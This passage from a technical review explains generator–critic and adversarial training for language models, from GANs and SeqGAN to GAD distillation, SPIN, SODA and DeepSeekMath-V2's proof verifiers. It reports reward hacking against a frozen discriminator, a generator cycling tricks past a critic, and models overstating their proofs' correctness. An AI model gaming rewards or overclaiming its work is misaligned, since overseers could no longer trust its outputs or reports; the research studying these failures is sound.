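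Because the ratings of the critiques rose only slightly, this result is weak evidence that better critiques do not help, but stronger evidence that using a bigger critic is a poor way to get better revisions. An example the researchers picked suggests one reason. For a martial-arts story, an 8-billion-parameter critic suggested adding a rival and strengthening the mentor's role, and the generator largely did so. A 32-billion-parameter critic suggested reworking the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue all at once. The judge preferred the second critique, but the generator carried out only scattered parts of it.

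Kim and colleagues therefore reward the critic using the Targeted Actionable Improvement Score (TAISCORE). A judge reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revision. It rates the critique's quality, how far the revision follows it, whether the part it criticised improved, and whether everything still fits the task. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which becomes the critic's reward. The judge is instructed to give a low score if the revision improved for reasons unrelated to the critique.

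Training alternates between the critic and the generator:

1. The critic writes four critiques of one draft, and the generator revises the draft separately under each. Each critique's reward is compared with the others by the formula (score − mean) / standard deviation. With scores of 4, 6, 6 and 8, the results are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so training makes the last critique more likely and the first less likely.
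2. The updated critic writes new critiques, and the generator revises its drafts. A judge that cannot see the critiques compares each revision with its draft. Some 2,000 of the preferred revisions, paired with their drafts, train the generator by direct preference optimization.

The researchers ran three rounds, so that the critic could adapt as the generator's weaknesses changed. They used the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B as both generator and critic, and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120B as judge. The scores below are for the generator writing without a critique.

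| Source of the generator's training pairs | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 72.33 |
| Untrained 120B critic | 75.41 |
| 8B critic rewarded for critique quality alone | 75.18 |
| 8B critic rewarded for better revisions alone | 75.63 |
| 8B critic rewarded with TAISCORE | 75.96 |
| The same, with alternating updates | 76.72 |

The headline gain, from 72.33 to 76.72, is over the untrained generator, and training with an ordinary large critic achieves most of it. Training the small critic with TAISCORE adds 0.55 points, and alternating the updates adds another 0.76. These smaller differences are less certain than the overall gain because the reported margins of error come from sampling one trained model three times, not from repeating the training. However, a blind comparison on 50 prompts supports them. By majority vote, three student annotators preferred the TAISCORE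 version on 35 prompts and the version trained with the 120B critic on 7. They preferred alternating updates to a single stage by 36 to 5.

Another experiment, run before the generator was trained, measured how much its writing improved without real guidance. Its WritingBench score rose by 0.97 points when it was simply asked to revise, and by 0.55 when it was given a critique written for a different task. With a critique of its actual draft, the score rose by 1.49 points if the critique came from the untrained 120B critic and 2.78 if it came from the TAISCORE critic. Roughly a third of the gain with the TAISCORE critic could therefore have come from a second attempt alone, which is why the quality of the revision is a misleading reward.

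The 8B critic beat the 120B model, but it was trained with rewards that the larger model supplied. When judging, the 120B model had the generator's response to each critique, which it did not have when writing critiques. That response is useful information, but the standard for good writing still comes from a model. When Claude Opus 4.8 scored the same material, its top choice matched the original judge's for 89.5% of prompts. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a quirk of one judge, though both models could favor the same kinds of writing.

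### Teaching the generator to critique

A developer can also train one model as both generator and critic. *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced 20% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning tasks with critique tasks. In an ordinary task, the model writes a program and receives a reward equal to the share of tests the program passes. In a critique task, it reads a problem and another model's program, then decides whether the program is correct. It receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label, which marks a program as correct if it passes more than 80% of the tests. The reward doesn't depend on the critique's wording, so all the outside information comes from running the programs.

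With a 4-billion-parameter model, the mixture raised the average score on a set of coding benchmarks to 47.2, compared with 45.7 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 44.8 for the untrained model. A half-and-half mixture scored 46.2. Training on critique tasks alone scored 44.5, slightly below the untrained model. Ruan and colleagues suggest that a model trained only to judge programs gets too little practice at writing them. They chose the best version of each model using one of the benchmarks in the average, which may inflate the scores a little. But the mixture also averaged 52.8 on logic puzzles, which played no part in that choice, compared with 48.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

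Despite the gain, the model was not a reliable critic of its own finished work. For each problem in one coding benchmark, the researchers had it write 10 programs and critique each one 64 times, then submitted the program with the most favourable verdicts. This did not improve its score. They think practice in critique helps the model reason more carefully while it is still working on an answer, but that the finished program alone gives it too little information to judge it.

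## How a generative adversarial network works and what changes with text

People often compare generator–critic loops to a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* and tested on small images. A GAN's generator and discriminator are both neural networks. Only the discriminator receives real data, so the generator learns about that data only through the discriminator.

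### The game

The generator G turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image, G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x and outputs D(x), the probability that x is real. Both networks train on the same quantity, the value function:

V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

V is high when the discriminator gives real images high probabilities and generated ones low probabilities. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it, which makes this a minimax game. The two updates alternate:

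1. Take a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjust the discriminator's weights to raise V.
2. Generate a new batch, and adjust the generator's weights to lower V while the discriminator stays fixed.

The second update uses a gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each of the generator's weights would affect V. The training program computes it by working backwards from the discriminator's output to the pixels of the image, and then from the pixels to the generator's weights. This calculation indicates how to change every pixel, so it gives the generator much more information than a judgment of real or fake alone would.

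For any fixed generator, there is a best possible discriminator. Suppose an image x has probability p_data(x) in the real data and p_g(x) from the generator. It contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V, and this sum is largest when

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Now let m be the average of the two distributions, (p_data + p_g)/2. Then D* equals p_data/2m, and substituting it into the value function gives

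V = KL(p_data, m) + KL(p_g, m) − log 4

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Half the sum of the two KL terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions match and log 2 (about 0.69) when they do not overlap at all. So against the best discriminator, V is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus log 4, and a generator that lowers V moves closer to the real data.

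To see the arithmetic, suppose a shop's staff begin half their replies with "Hello" and half with "Hi", while a generator begins 90% of its replies with "Hello" and 10% with "Hi".

| Greeting | Staff | Generator | Best discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5/1.4 = 0.357 |
| Hi | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5/0.6 = 0.833 |

The value is 0.5 log 0.357 + 0.5 log 0.833 + 0.9 log 0.643 + 0.1 log 0.167, or about −1.183. A perfect match would give −log 4, or about −1.386. The divergence is half the difference, about 0.10. If the generator reduces "Hello" to 80% of its output, the divergence falls to about 0.05. At 50%, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for both greetings and does no better than chance.

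Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator's distribution converges to the real one if the discriminator is optimal at every step and each update changes the distribution directly and by a small enough amount. Actual training adjusts network weights instead of probabilities, and the discriminator is never quite optimal, so the proof does not guarantee that training will succeed.

### Why GAN training fails

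A discriminator can be too accurate to give useful feedback. Early in training, generated images are obviously fake, and the discriminator might give one a 1% probability of being real. The gradient of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's raw score (the number it converts into a probability) is then only 0.01 in size, so the generator hardly changes. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead, which makes the gradient 0.99 and keeps the game's balance point the same.

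In the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Goodfellow argued that with a suitable generator loss there is no need to limit the discriminator, since only the best discriminator compares the two distributions correctly. But in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) found that the replacement loss can make the updates unstable as the discriminator improves. They trained a GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through its data, froze the generator each time, and trained a new discriminator. It soon separated real from generated images perfectly, sometimes within 50 updates, even after 25 passes, when the generated images looked remarkably good. They explain this by arguing that real and generated images each occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible images, and that two such surfaces hardly ever coincide. The Jensen–Shannon divergence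 then stays at log 2 however close the surfaces are, so it gives the generator no direction to improve in.

The two networks can also keep adjusting to each other without settling. Goodfellow's tutorial illustrates this with the value function V = xy, where one player adjusts x to lower V and the other adjusts y to raise it. The balance point is x = y = 0. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the second player increases y. Once y is positive, the first player reduces x, and when x becomes negative, the second player reduces y again. With infinitely small steps, x and y circle the balance point forever at the same distance, and with larger steps they can spiral outwards. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) proves that a GAN with one adjustable number in each network also fails to converge unless its designers add a stabilising training term.

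Mode collapse occurs when a generator produces only a few of the kinds of output found in its target. In the greetings example, it can start if the discriminator stays fixed at 0.357 for "Hello" and 0.833 for "Hi", because the generator's best response is then to write "Hi" every time. The best discriminator for that generator gives "Hello" a probability of 1 and "Hi" 0.333, so the generator's best response changes to writing "Hello" every time, and it never learns to use both.

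Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, describe every ordinary generator update as a partial collapse of this kind. They trained a GAN on points that formed eight clusters in a circle, and its output moved from cluster to cluster, covering only one at a time. To fix this, they calculated how the discriminator would respond over its next several updates and included that response in the generator's gradient. When they calculated 10 updates ahead, the generator covered all eight clusters. In a harder test with 1,000 kinds of image and a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the number of kinds the generator produced rose from about 31 to 327.

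Later work suggests that these failures depend heavily on the loss function. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) scored each generated image relative to a real one, so the generator couldn't succeed by moving all its images just past a single dividing line. They also penalised the discriminator for steep changes in its score around both real and generated images. Their GAN produced all 1,000 kinds of image in a similar test, compared with 693 for the classic loss with the same penalties. They proved that training converges if it starts close enough to the balance point, though the networks usually aren't that close early in training.

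### Why text needs a different method

Training can make a pixel in an image slightly brighter, whereas there is no word 1% of the way from "Hello" to "Hi". A language model's probabilities can change smoothly, but choosing a token from them is a discrete step that no gradient passes through. The discriminator can still score the finished text, but it can't provide a small correction to each word.

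Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) avoided this obstacle in *SeqGAN* by using the discriminator's score as a reward for reinforcement learning. They hoped to improve on ordinary next-token training, in which a model always continues real text and never practises continuing its own, possibly flawed, text. SeqGAN works as follows:

1. Train the generator on real text in the ordinary way, then train the discriminator to tell real text from the generator's.
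2. Have the generator write a sequence. To value each token, the generator completes the text from that point several times, and the discriminator scores the completions. If four completions score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the token's value is 0.5.
3. Adjust the generator's weights in the direction Σ value × ∇ log(probability of the token), summed over the sequence. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient. This makes tokens with high values more likely relative to those with low values.
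4. Retrain the discriminator on real text and new generated text, then repeat from step 2.

Step 3 is a policy gradient. It needs the gradient of the generator's probabilities, which are smooth, and uses the discriminator's score only as a number. The method therefore works with text, but the generator doesn't get the detailed guidance that an image generator gets for each pixel. The repeated completions provide some of that guidance because they can be used to estimate which tokens helped.

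To measure quality exactly, Yu and colleagues used a randomly initialised network as the source of the "real" sequences. They calculated the average penalty, −log p, that this network assigned to the generators' output. SeqGAN scored 8.736 and ordinary training 9.038 (lower is better). In another test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged 54% of SeqGAN's poems to be human-written, compared with 42% of those from ordinary training and 60% of the real ones. However, training was fragile, because the discriminator's scores became misleading if the generator had many updates before the discriminator had any.

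Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) showed in *Language GANs Falling Short* that the penalty score doesn't measure variety, since a generator that repeats one highly probable sequence does very well on it. They lowered the temperature setting of an ordinarily trained model, which makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.4, the model scored 5.50, far better than SeqGAN, without any adversarial training. When they compared the quality and variety of models' output across a range of temperatures, ordinary training gave a better trade-off on real text than any GAN they tested. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) substantially narrowed the gap, but its measures gave conflicting results about which approach was better overall.

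SeqGAN's discriminator compares real text with the generator's output. This is a different way to use the same real text that ordinary training uses, so it adds no outside information.

### Imitation and prediction

SeqGAN closely resembles the method in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), which trains an agent to copy an expert from recordings of the expert's actions and the situations in which the expert took them. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's situation–action pairs from the agent's, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to produce pairs that look like the expert's. An optional term encourages varied actions. Without it, the method in theory minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of pairs, as a GAN does. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

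The alternative is behavioural cloning, which trains the agent to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation, much like supervised fine-tuning. Small errors can then lead the agent into situations the expert never faced, where it makes larger errors. Ho and Ermon compared the methods on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, controlling a humanoid body, their method matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed less expert data on one other task. It also requires no practice in the environment, whereas their method requires a lot.

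In *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, Pfau and Vinyals (2016) connect GANs to a family of reinforcement learning methods. In an actor-critic method, one model (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) learns to predict the reward they will bring. The actor uses these predictions to improve. Only the critic has direct access to the reward, just as only the discriminator in a GAN has direct access to the real data.

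An actor and a critic normally have compatible aims, since the critic's accurate predictions help the actor earn more reward. Pfau and Vinyals show why a GAN is different by treating it as an unusual actor-critic problem. The actor, which is the generator, produces an image, and the environment randomly shows the critic either that image or a real one. The reward is 1 if the critic is shown a real image and 0 otherwise, so the actor cannot affect it. When the actor moves towards images that the critic rates highly, the critic learns that those images bring no reward and lowers their rating. The conflict comes from rewarding an image for its origin. A critic that assesses correctness has no such conflict with the generator, because a better answer can earn a higher score without making the critic wrong.

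### How far the comparison holds

A GAN differs from most language-model loops mainly in that its discriminator relies on real examples, while most critic agents rely on a rubric or their own judgement. Real examples contain information that nobody has written down as a rule. If a generator always writes "Hello", a discriminator can learn that "Hi" is missing, whereas a verifier that only checks replies against the refund policy will keep accepting "Hello". But a discriminator also rewards the flaws in its examples. If staff misapply the refund policy in 5% of their replies, a generator that matches those replies perfectly will misapply it just as often.

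Some recent loops for language models do use a discriminator. Generative Adversarial Distillation, from *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* by Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), trains one to tell a student model's text from a teacher model's, so the teacher's text takes the place of real data. The table compares this type of loop with one that trains a verifier on answers with known verdicts and one in which a harness (the program around the models) passes drafts and comments between prompted agents.

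| | Discriminator | Trained verifier | Prompted agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the critic see real data? | Yes in a GAN or SeqGAN; teacher text in Generative Adversarial Distillation | It sees correct verdicts, for example from known solutions or program tests, but needs no human-written answers to imitate | Only if the harness supplies documents, examples or test results |
| Does each side learn? | Yes, in alternating updates | The verifier does, and the generator can too | Neither model's weights change, though the draft may improve |
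| Are their interests opposed? | Yes, since one side's gain in V is the other's loss | Not usually, since a correct answer and a correct verdict can both earn full reward | Only in the instructions, such as a prompt to look for faults |
| What is the end point? | The generator matches the examples and the discriminator can only guess | The generator's answers are correct and the verifier recognises them | The critic accepts the draft or the harness reaches its limit on rounds |

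## Training a language model against a discriminator

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft, November 2025) presents Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), a method for learning from proprietary teacher models that provide text but no token probabilities. GAD applies the GAN design to language models almost literally, with the student as the generator and the teacher's answers in place of real data. Unlike fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, GAD gives the student feedback on its own answers.

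### How GAD works

The researchers sent 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations to GPT-5-Chat and stored its answers. These answers are the only outside information in the training. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an extra layer that outputs a single score, D, for a prompt and an answer. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. In a warm-up pass through the data, the student learns to imitate the teacher's answers, while the discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's.
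2. The student writes eight new answers to each prompt in a batch, and the discriminator scores them. Each score is the reward for that answer. Reinforcement learning compares it with the other seven, using (score − mean) / standard deviation, and makes the better answers more likely.
3. The discriminator trains on the new answers, each paired with the teacher's answer to the same prompt. Steps 2 and 3 alternate for two more passes through the data.

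The discriminator's loss for each pair is

−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u)

If the teacher's answer scores 2 and the student's scores 1, the loss is 0.31. It is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.31 if they are reversed. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, whereas a classic GAN discriminator judges each item separately as real or fake. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 48.9 on the main test with this loss and 47.9 with the classic type.

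The two models also need to be well matched. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full warm-up, 49.7 without the student's warm-up and 49.0 without the discriminator's. Plain imitation scored 49.2, so adversarial training brought no improvement when the discriminator was not warmed up. Pairing the 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8.

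### Results

GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test question and scored both that answer and the student's out of 10. The reported figure is the student's score as a percentage of the two scores combined, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. The table shows the results for the largest student, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Only the LMSYS questions come from the same collection as the training prompts.

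| | LMSYS | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna | Average LMSYS answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 50.0 | 49.1 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 322 tokens |
| Plain imitation | 50.6 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 49.7 | 319 tokens |
| GAD | 52.1 | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.6 | 439 tokens |
| Teacher (GPT-5-Chat) | 51.7 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.9 | 329 tokens |

The differences are modest. If GPT-4o scored its own answer 8 out of 10, a share of 50.6% would mean a score of about 8.2 for the student, and 52.1% would mean about 8.7. But GAD beat imitation for all five students on all four tests. Human annotators also compared answers from three GAD-trained students with answers from the original and imitation-trained versions of the same models. In almost every comparison, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

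The GAD student's answers were a third longer than the teacher's. If GPT-4o's scores are biased towards longer answers, length could explain part of the gain, including the student's small lead over its teacher. The researchers also used GPT-4o scores to choose which saved version of each model to report.

A later replication at Meta found a smaller and less certain benefit. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, trained two students with GAD and had three other models judge them. GAD's average score was higher than imitation's for all six pairs of student and judge, by 0.1 to 2.4 points.

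### Why the discriminator has to keep learning

Ye and colleagues also tested a frozen discriminator. After warming up a student, they froze it and trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and used it as an ordinary reward model to train the student. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the student began reward hacking, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. They saw no reward hacking over the whole training run when the discriminator kept learning.

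A frozen discriminator has learned only how the teacher differed from an earlier version of the student. If a teacher's replies to customers are slightly longer than the student's because they explain the refund policy, the discriminator may learn to give longer replies higher scores. This works for replies of roughly the lengths it has seen, but the student can then raise its reward by adding more and more paragraphs. If the discriminator keeps training, its data soon includes these overlong replies, labeled as the student's, alongside much shorter ones from the teacher, and it stops giving higher scores for extra length.

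This protection is incomplete, as the 439-token average suggests. It also depends on having the teacher's answers as a fixed reference. Retraining a critic on the student's latest answers would not help without some information from outside the student about what was wrong with them.

### Which of the teacher's answers the student learns

Ye and colleagues ran a toy experiment in which the teacher produced digits from 0 to 9 from a distribution with several peaks, and the student could represent only one peak. A student trained by imitation spread its output across all the teacher's peaks and the gaps between them, while a student trained with GAD concentrated its output on peaks it could reach.

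The loss explains the difference. Let t(y) and s(y) be the teacher's and student's probabilities for an answer y. Ma and colleagues prove that the best possible discriminator gives y the score log(t(y)/s(y)), plus a constant for each prompt. Averaged over the student's own answers, this reward is −Σ s log(s/t) plus the constant. Training the student to increase this reward therefore reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ s log(s/t), while imitation reduces the divergence in the opposite direction, Σ t log(t/s).

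Suppose the teacher outputs 2 half the time and 7 the other half.

| Student | Imitation: Σ t log(t/s) | GAD: Σ s log(s/t) |
|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 2 | Infinite | 0.69 |
| Outputs 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 equally often | 1.10 | Infinite |

Imitation heavily penalises the student for leaving out anything the teacher might produce, whereas GAD heavily penalises outputs the teacher would never produce. When the student is too small to match everything the teacher does, GAD may give better individual answers. However, those answers are less varied, and variety also matters in deployed models.

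In practice, GAD falls far short of a GAN's theoretical end point, where the discriminator does no better than chance. In one of the Meta runs, the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's 89% of the time, averaged over training. Evidently, a judge can score a student's answers close to its teacher's even when the two are still easy to tell apart.

### Expert answers instead of a teacher's

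Adversarial training can also use expert answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) aims to teach models to reason on tasks where no program can check the result. Expert examples usually contain an answer but not the reasoning behind it, so a model that imitates them learns to answer straight away. In this method, the generator reasons first and a critic compares only its final answer with the expert's, so the generator can learn any reasoning that leads to expert-like answers.

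One language model plays both generator and critic. As critic, it reasons about the two answers, then picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns 1 point for picking the expert's answer, the generator earns 1 if the critic picks the generator's answer, and both earn part of a point for a tie. In one of the settings tested, a tie earns the critic 0.55 points, so it expects a higher score by declaring a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. Without the tie option, a critic facing two equally good answers has to guess, which makes the generator's reward random.

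The table shows accuracy on two mathematical tasks and, for poetry, the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's. The results for Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the other results come from a 7-billion-parameter model.

| | Countdown | DeepMath | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
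| Imitation of expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Contest with the critic | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | Not possible |

Training a model against a critic makes much better use of expert answers than imitation does, but training with a verifier still works better where one exists. Training with a verifier is also faster, because its feedback is reliable from the start, while the critic first has to learn what distinguishes an expert's answer. On poetry, the rewards of both the model and the critic rose and fell during training. The model's test results also fluctuated but improved overall.

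### Keeping old answers

Cai and colleagues found that the generator could cycle through a fixed set of tricks. As the critic learned to reject the latest trick, it forgot the earlier ones, so they worked again. To prevent this, the researchers drew half of the critic's training comparisons from a store of all past answers. Without this store, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with imitation. Removing any of the other parts they tested made less difference.

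Ma and colleagues added a similar store to GAD. Half of each discriminator batch consists of the student's answers from recent steps, paired with the teacher's answers to the same prompts. These "persistent negatives" replace new answers in the batch, so training the discriminator takes no extra computation. The student still learns only from its latest answers.

Suppose the teacher gives a correct answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, while the current student does the reverse. The best discriminator's scores for the two answers differ by log 16, or 2.77. If the stored answers are half correct and half wrong, and the discriminator is trained against an equal mix of stored and current answers, that mix is 35% correct and 65% wrong. The gap shrinks to 2.01, so the score depends less on the student's current behaviour. With only two kinds of answer, however, dividing the scores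 by their standard deviation cancels the change in the gap. The stored answers can affect the student only when there are more kinds of answer and the relative spacing or order of their scores changes.

Persistent negatives raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over those of GAD, depending on the student and the judge. Scores were higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test, though these results are not independent because all three judges scored the same answers. In one pair of runs, the discriminator's accuracy fell below 50% once with the store and six times without it. The researchers acknowledge that this does not show that a steadier discriminator caused the better scores.

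*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) reports that GAD's reward can also exaggerate trivial differences between answers. For some prompts, the discriminator gives all the student's answers nearly the same score, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation of those scores turns the differences into full-sized rewards. Scores were this close for about 8.5% or 15% of prompts throughout training, depending on the threshold. A proposed recalibration kept the share below 2%.

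### Training without a discriminator

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) had already removed the need for a separate discriminator. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) started with a model trained on a set of example answers and used it to answer 50,000 of the same prompts. They then trained it to prefer the dataset's answers to its own, and repeated the process with answers from the new version. An answer's score is λ log(new probability/old probability), where λ controls the size of the update, so the model acts as its own discriminator. The loss closely resembles that of direct preference optimization.

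With ideal training, each round changes the model's probabilities according to

new probability ∝ old probability × (data probability / old probability)^(1/λ)

If half the replies in the data begin with "Hello" and the model uses it 90% of the time, then with λ = 2 the share falls to 75% after one round and 63% after two. Once the model matches the data, the ratio is 1 and the model stops changing. The researchers recognise that this limits what the model can learn. Over four rounds, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with smaller gains each time. The researchers describe the dataset's answers as human, but OpenAI models had generated the conversations, so the outside information came from a stronger model, as in distillation.

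In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with a stronger teacher and only one round. They had the untrained student answer each prompt once. After warming up the student on the teacher's answers, they trained it with direct preference optimization, using the teacher's answer as preferred and the student's original answer as rejected. They call this semi-on-policy because the rejected answers come from the student but never change.

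SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test, and scored 0.9 points higher on average. Training a 7-billion-parameter student took about 4 hours instead of 40 and used 27% less memory per GPU. The savings are more convincing than the difference in quality, because the GAD scores come from the original GAD paper, where students generated answers with random sampling, while SODA's students always chose the most likely token. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a discriminator is essential.

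The rejected answers need to come from the student. Replacing them with another model's answers lowered scores by about 1 point, and using deliberately bad answers lowered them by 1.5 to 2.2 points. Replacing them with newer answers from the student partway through training also lowered scores, by 0.7 to 1.7 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the improved student's answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. For the same reason, they expect the method to suit small students better than very large ones. SPIN benefited from new answers, but it also kept those from the previous round.

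Old answers work for SODA even though a frozen discriminator failed badly, probably because direct preference optimization never scores new answers during training. In reinforcement learning, the student keeps trying new answers and can find ones that the discriminator overrates. Constantly retraining the discriminator may therefore solve a problem created by using a learned reward.

Another alternative is to replace the discriminator with written criteria. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the teacher model read four of its own answers and eight of the student's, then write a rubric of 4 to 12 weighted criteria. In a separate step, the teacher checks each student answer against the rubric without being told which model wrote it. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the weight of all the criteria. The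 rubric changes as the student does, without the need to train a critic.

Hong and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter student on mathematics, with GPT-5.2 as teacher. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy without extended reasoning rose from 24.2% to 65.0% with rubrics, but only to 27.5% with GAD. The researchers suggest that the student started so far from the teacher that the discriminator could easily distinguish their answers, and so learned little about which of the student's answers were better. The gap between the two methods was much smaller when the student could reason at length, with accuracy rising from 70.4% to 75.4% with rubrics and to 70.7% with GAD.

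Most of the benefit remains without rubrics: when the teacher gave each student answer only an overall score, accuracy without extended reasoning reached 62.5%. Rubrics that the teacher wrote once, from its own answers alone, gave 61.4%. All these methods have the teacher assess the student's answers throughout training, whereas GAD uses only a stored set of the teacher's answers. The comparison is therefore at least as much evidence for getting more information from the teacher as for using rubrics instead of discriminators. The researchers estimate that this extra information costs about $1,500 in API fees for the full rubric-based training.

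## Training a generator and a verifier in turns

A verifier can check any answer, whoever wrote it, so a generator can learn from it even on problems for which nobody has supplied a good answer. The generator and the verifier can also train in turns. The generator's new answers include mistakes that the verifier has not seen before, and these become training data for the verifier. The improved verifier then gives the generator more accurate rewards. This works only if there is a way to establish which answers are actually wrong.

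*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of this kind that the Chinese company DeepSeek built for mathematical proofs. Reinforcement learning had already made models very good at competition problems with numerical answers, which a program can check against the known solutions. But a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and a proof problem may have no number to check. Models trained on final answers also tended to accept proofs with obvious logical flaws.

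### Grading proofs and checking the grader

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, favouring olympiad problems that ask for proofs. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

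The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score on the same scale. Its reward in the first version was

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

or nothing if the response was in the wrong format. This reward ignores the list of faults. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its fourth step divides by a quantity that could be zero. A verifier that misses this step, invents an error in the second step and gives the proof 0 still earns full reward. Its score is right, but anyone who used its analysis to repair the proof would change the wrong step.

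Shao and colleagues therefore added meta-verification, which checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier on those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so the verifier would earn 0 for inventing the error in the second step.

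On proofs set aside for validation, the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate. But the meta-verifier also supplied the reward, so some of the rise could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier tends to accept. Expert grades of the new analyses would be stronger evidence.

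### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The generator can use the verifier's score as its reward, but Shao and colleagues also wanted it to find faults in its own work. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

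The verifier supplies the proof score. The self-assessment score is 1 − |generator's own score − verifier's score|, multiplied by the meta-verification score for the generator's written analysis. A response in the wrong format gets zero reward. The table gives the total reward when the format is valid and the analysis gets the highest meta-verification score.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator claims 1 | Generator claims 0.5 | Generator claims 0 |
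|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The generator receives no reward for a wrong proof that it rates as correct, but 0.24 if it reports the fault. For a half-right proof, it receives 0.50 if it rates the proof as fully correct and 0.62 if it rates it accurately. The proof counts for more than the assessment, so the generator cannot score well by writing bad proofs and reporting their faults. Its best strategy is to find and fix as many faults as possible before finishing.

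The formula gives less encouragement to express doubt. Suppose the generator estimates that a proof has a 70% chance of deserving a score of 1 and a 30% chance of deserving 0. Claiming 1 adds 0.17 to the reward on average, claiming 0.5 adds 0.12, and claiming 0 adds 0.07. The generator therefore gets the highest expected reward by claiming that the proof is complete, despite the substantial chance that it deserves 0.

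### Replacing human labels

Each round of training starts with the verifier. The generator then starts from the verifier's weights and learns to write proofs. From the second round onwards, the verifier starts from a model that combines both abilities. As the proofs improve, their faults become harder to find, and grading them takes experts longer. The researchers first helped the experts by giving them several of the verifier's analyses for each proof, then automated the labelling:

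1. The verifier analyses each new proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier reviews each analysis that reports a fault, also several times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the reviews confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses give the proof the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes its label. If no fault survives review, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or out of the dataset.

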